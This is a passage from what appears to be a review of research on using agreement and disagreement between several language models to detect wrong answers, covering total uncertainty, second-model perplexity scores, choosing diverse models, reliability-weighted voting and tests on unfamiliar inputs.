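If a model always gives the same wrong date, its own uncertainty is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that date, the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement between models. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most self-consistent, Hamidieh and colleagues found significantly more disagreement between models about the wrong answers than the right ones.

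A further experiment compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, both methods abstained on the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 66.2% using the model's own uncertainty and 69.2% using total uncertainty. Averaged over all levels of abstention, total uncertainty gave the lowest error rate on all ten data sets.

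Cross-model disagreement alone did worse than the model's own uncertainty on seven of the ten tasks. As with forests, total uncertainty was the better basis for abstaining. Disagreement did worst on tasks with many good answers, such as summarising an article, because two models can write different summaries that are both right.

#### Checking an answer with another model

The second model doesn't have to write its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and calculate how probable each token was. Their main score is the perplexity of the answer:

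exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the second model gives token t. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 each, the score is 1.25. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10, which suggests an error.

The score is label-free, meaning that it needs no questions with known answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, its average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. Having the second model solve each mathematics problem itself and comparing the final answers worked much better but required more computation. This method's AUROC was 0.90, though across a slightly different set of model pairs.

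The method can fail badly when the models share gaps in their knowledge. For one pair answering trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, so the second model tended to assign higher probability to the wrong answers than to the right ones. The first model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to check whether a given pair works.

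### Choosing models that fail differently

Developers often use models from several companies in the hope that their errors will be more independent. Evidence on whether this works is mixed.

In Kim and colleagues' HuggingFace data, a shared architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and a shared company raised it by 6.6, compared with only 2.2 for a shared company on Helm. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, so it provides little evidence about lineage. In the Colombian test, models grouped by ability rather than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

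Gorbett and colleagues' results may explain part of the conflict. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing models from different families can lower the correlation without much changing the number of shared errors, because that number also depends on how often each model is wrong.

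Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose models by their writing instead of their origin. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and applied file compression to pairs of responses. Two responses that share many patterns compress better together than separately. They corrected this measure of similarity for the responses' length and the characters they contained.

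They then selected the 200 most diverse sets of five models and compared them with random sets of similar accuracy on ten other tests. A set answered a question only if at least three models agreed. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

| Sets of five models | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 | 13.6% |
| Random, with similar accuracy | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15.1% |

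The majority answer was wrong about a tenth less often with diverse sets of five models than with less diverse sets. When the rule required four of the five models to agree, the diverse sets answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

#### Giving better models more weight

A system can also give some models more weight than others. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's reliability without an answer key. The program infers the right answers from the models' responses, rates each model by how often it gave those answers, and repeats both steps until the ratings settle. With two candidate answers, a model with reliability π gets a weight of ln(π/(1 − π)). A model with reliability 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39, so it can outvote three models with reliability 0.6, whose weights add up to 1.22.

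Nine small models combined this way answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer. If several models share a mistake, their agreement may raise their estimated reliability and give them more weight.

Kohli tried a related method on the nine judges, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. Those judges had fairly similar error rates, from 28% to 36%, so weighting them could correct little. Rozza and colleagues had chosen models for their variety in size, subject and family.

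### Hard questions and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these studies tested hard or ambiguous questions rather than unfamiliar inputs. Kim and colleagues, Hamidieh and colleagues, Gorbett and Jana, Tieman and Markou, and Rozza and colleagues all used standard sets of questions, and Kohli used sentence pairs on which people often disagree. Gorbett and colleagues tested their detector on data sets that were new to the detector and the classifiers, but not necessarily to the language models. Developers rarely publish all the text that a language model was trained on, so outsiders often can't tell whether a question is unfamiliar to it.

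Three questions in the Colombian test are clearer cases. One concerned a court ruling from 2024, which Manrique and colleagues consider too recent for the models' training data. Only one of the 15 models got it right. The other two required a document that the models did not receive. No model got the first of these right, and one model got the second right. Random guessing would have produced nearly four right answers per question, so the models probably tended to choose the same wrong options. Manrique and colleagues picked out these questions as some of the hardest of the 305, so the results don't show how often models agree when they lack the necessary information.

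Manchingal and colleagues came closest to testing inputs that a system should not answer. They corrupted the context supplied with multiple-choice questions and measured how often the fine-tuned copies still agreed enough to give a single answer. The rate fell from 87–92% with intact context to 65–71% with corrupted context. Some of these answers may have been correct because the models may have known them without the context. Still, the copies' disagreement prevented a single answer on only about a third of the questions with corrupted context, compared with about a tenth when the context was intact.
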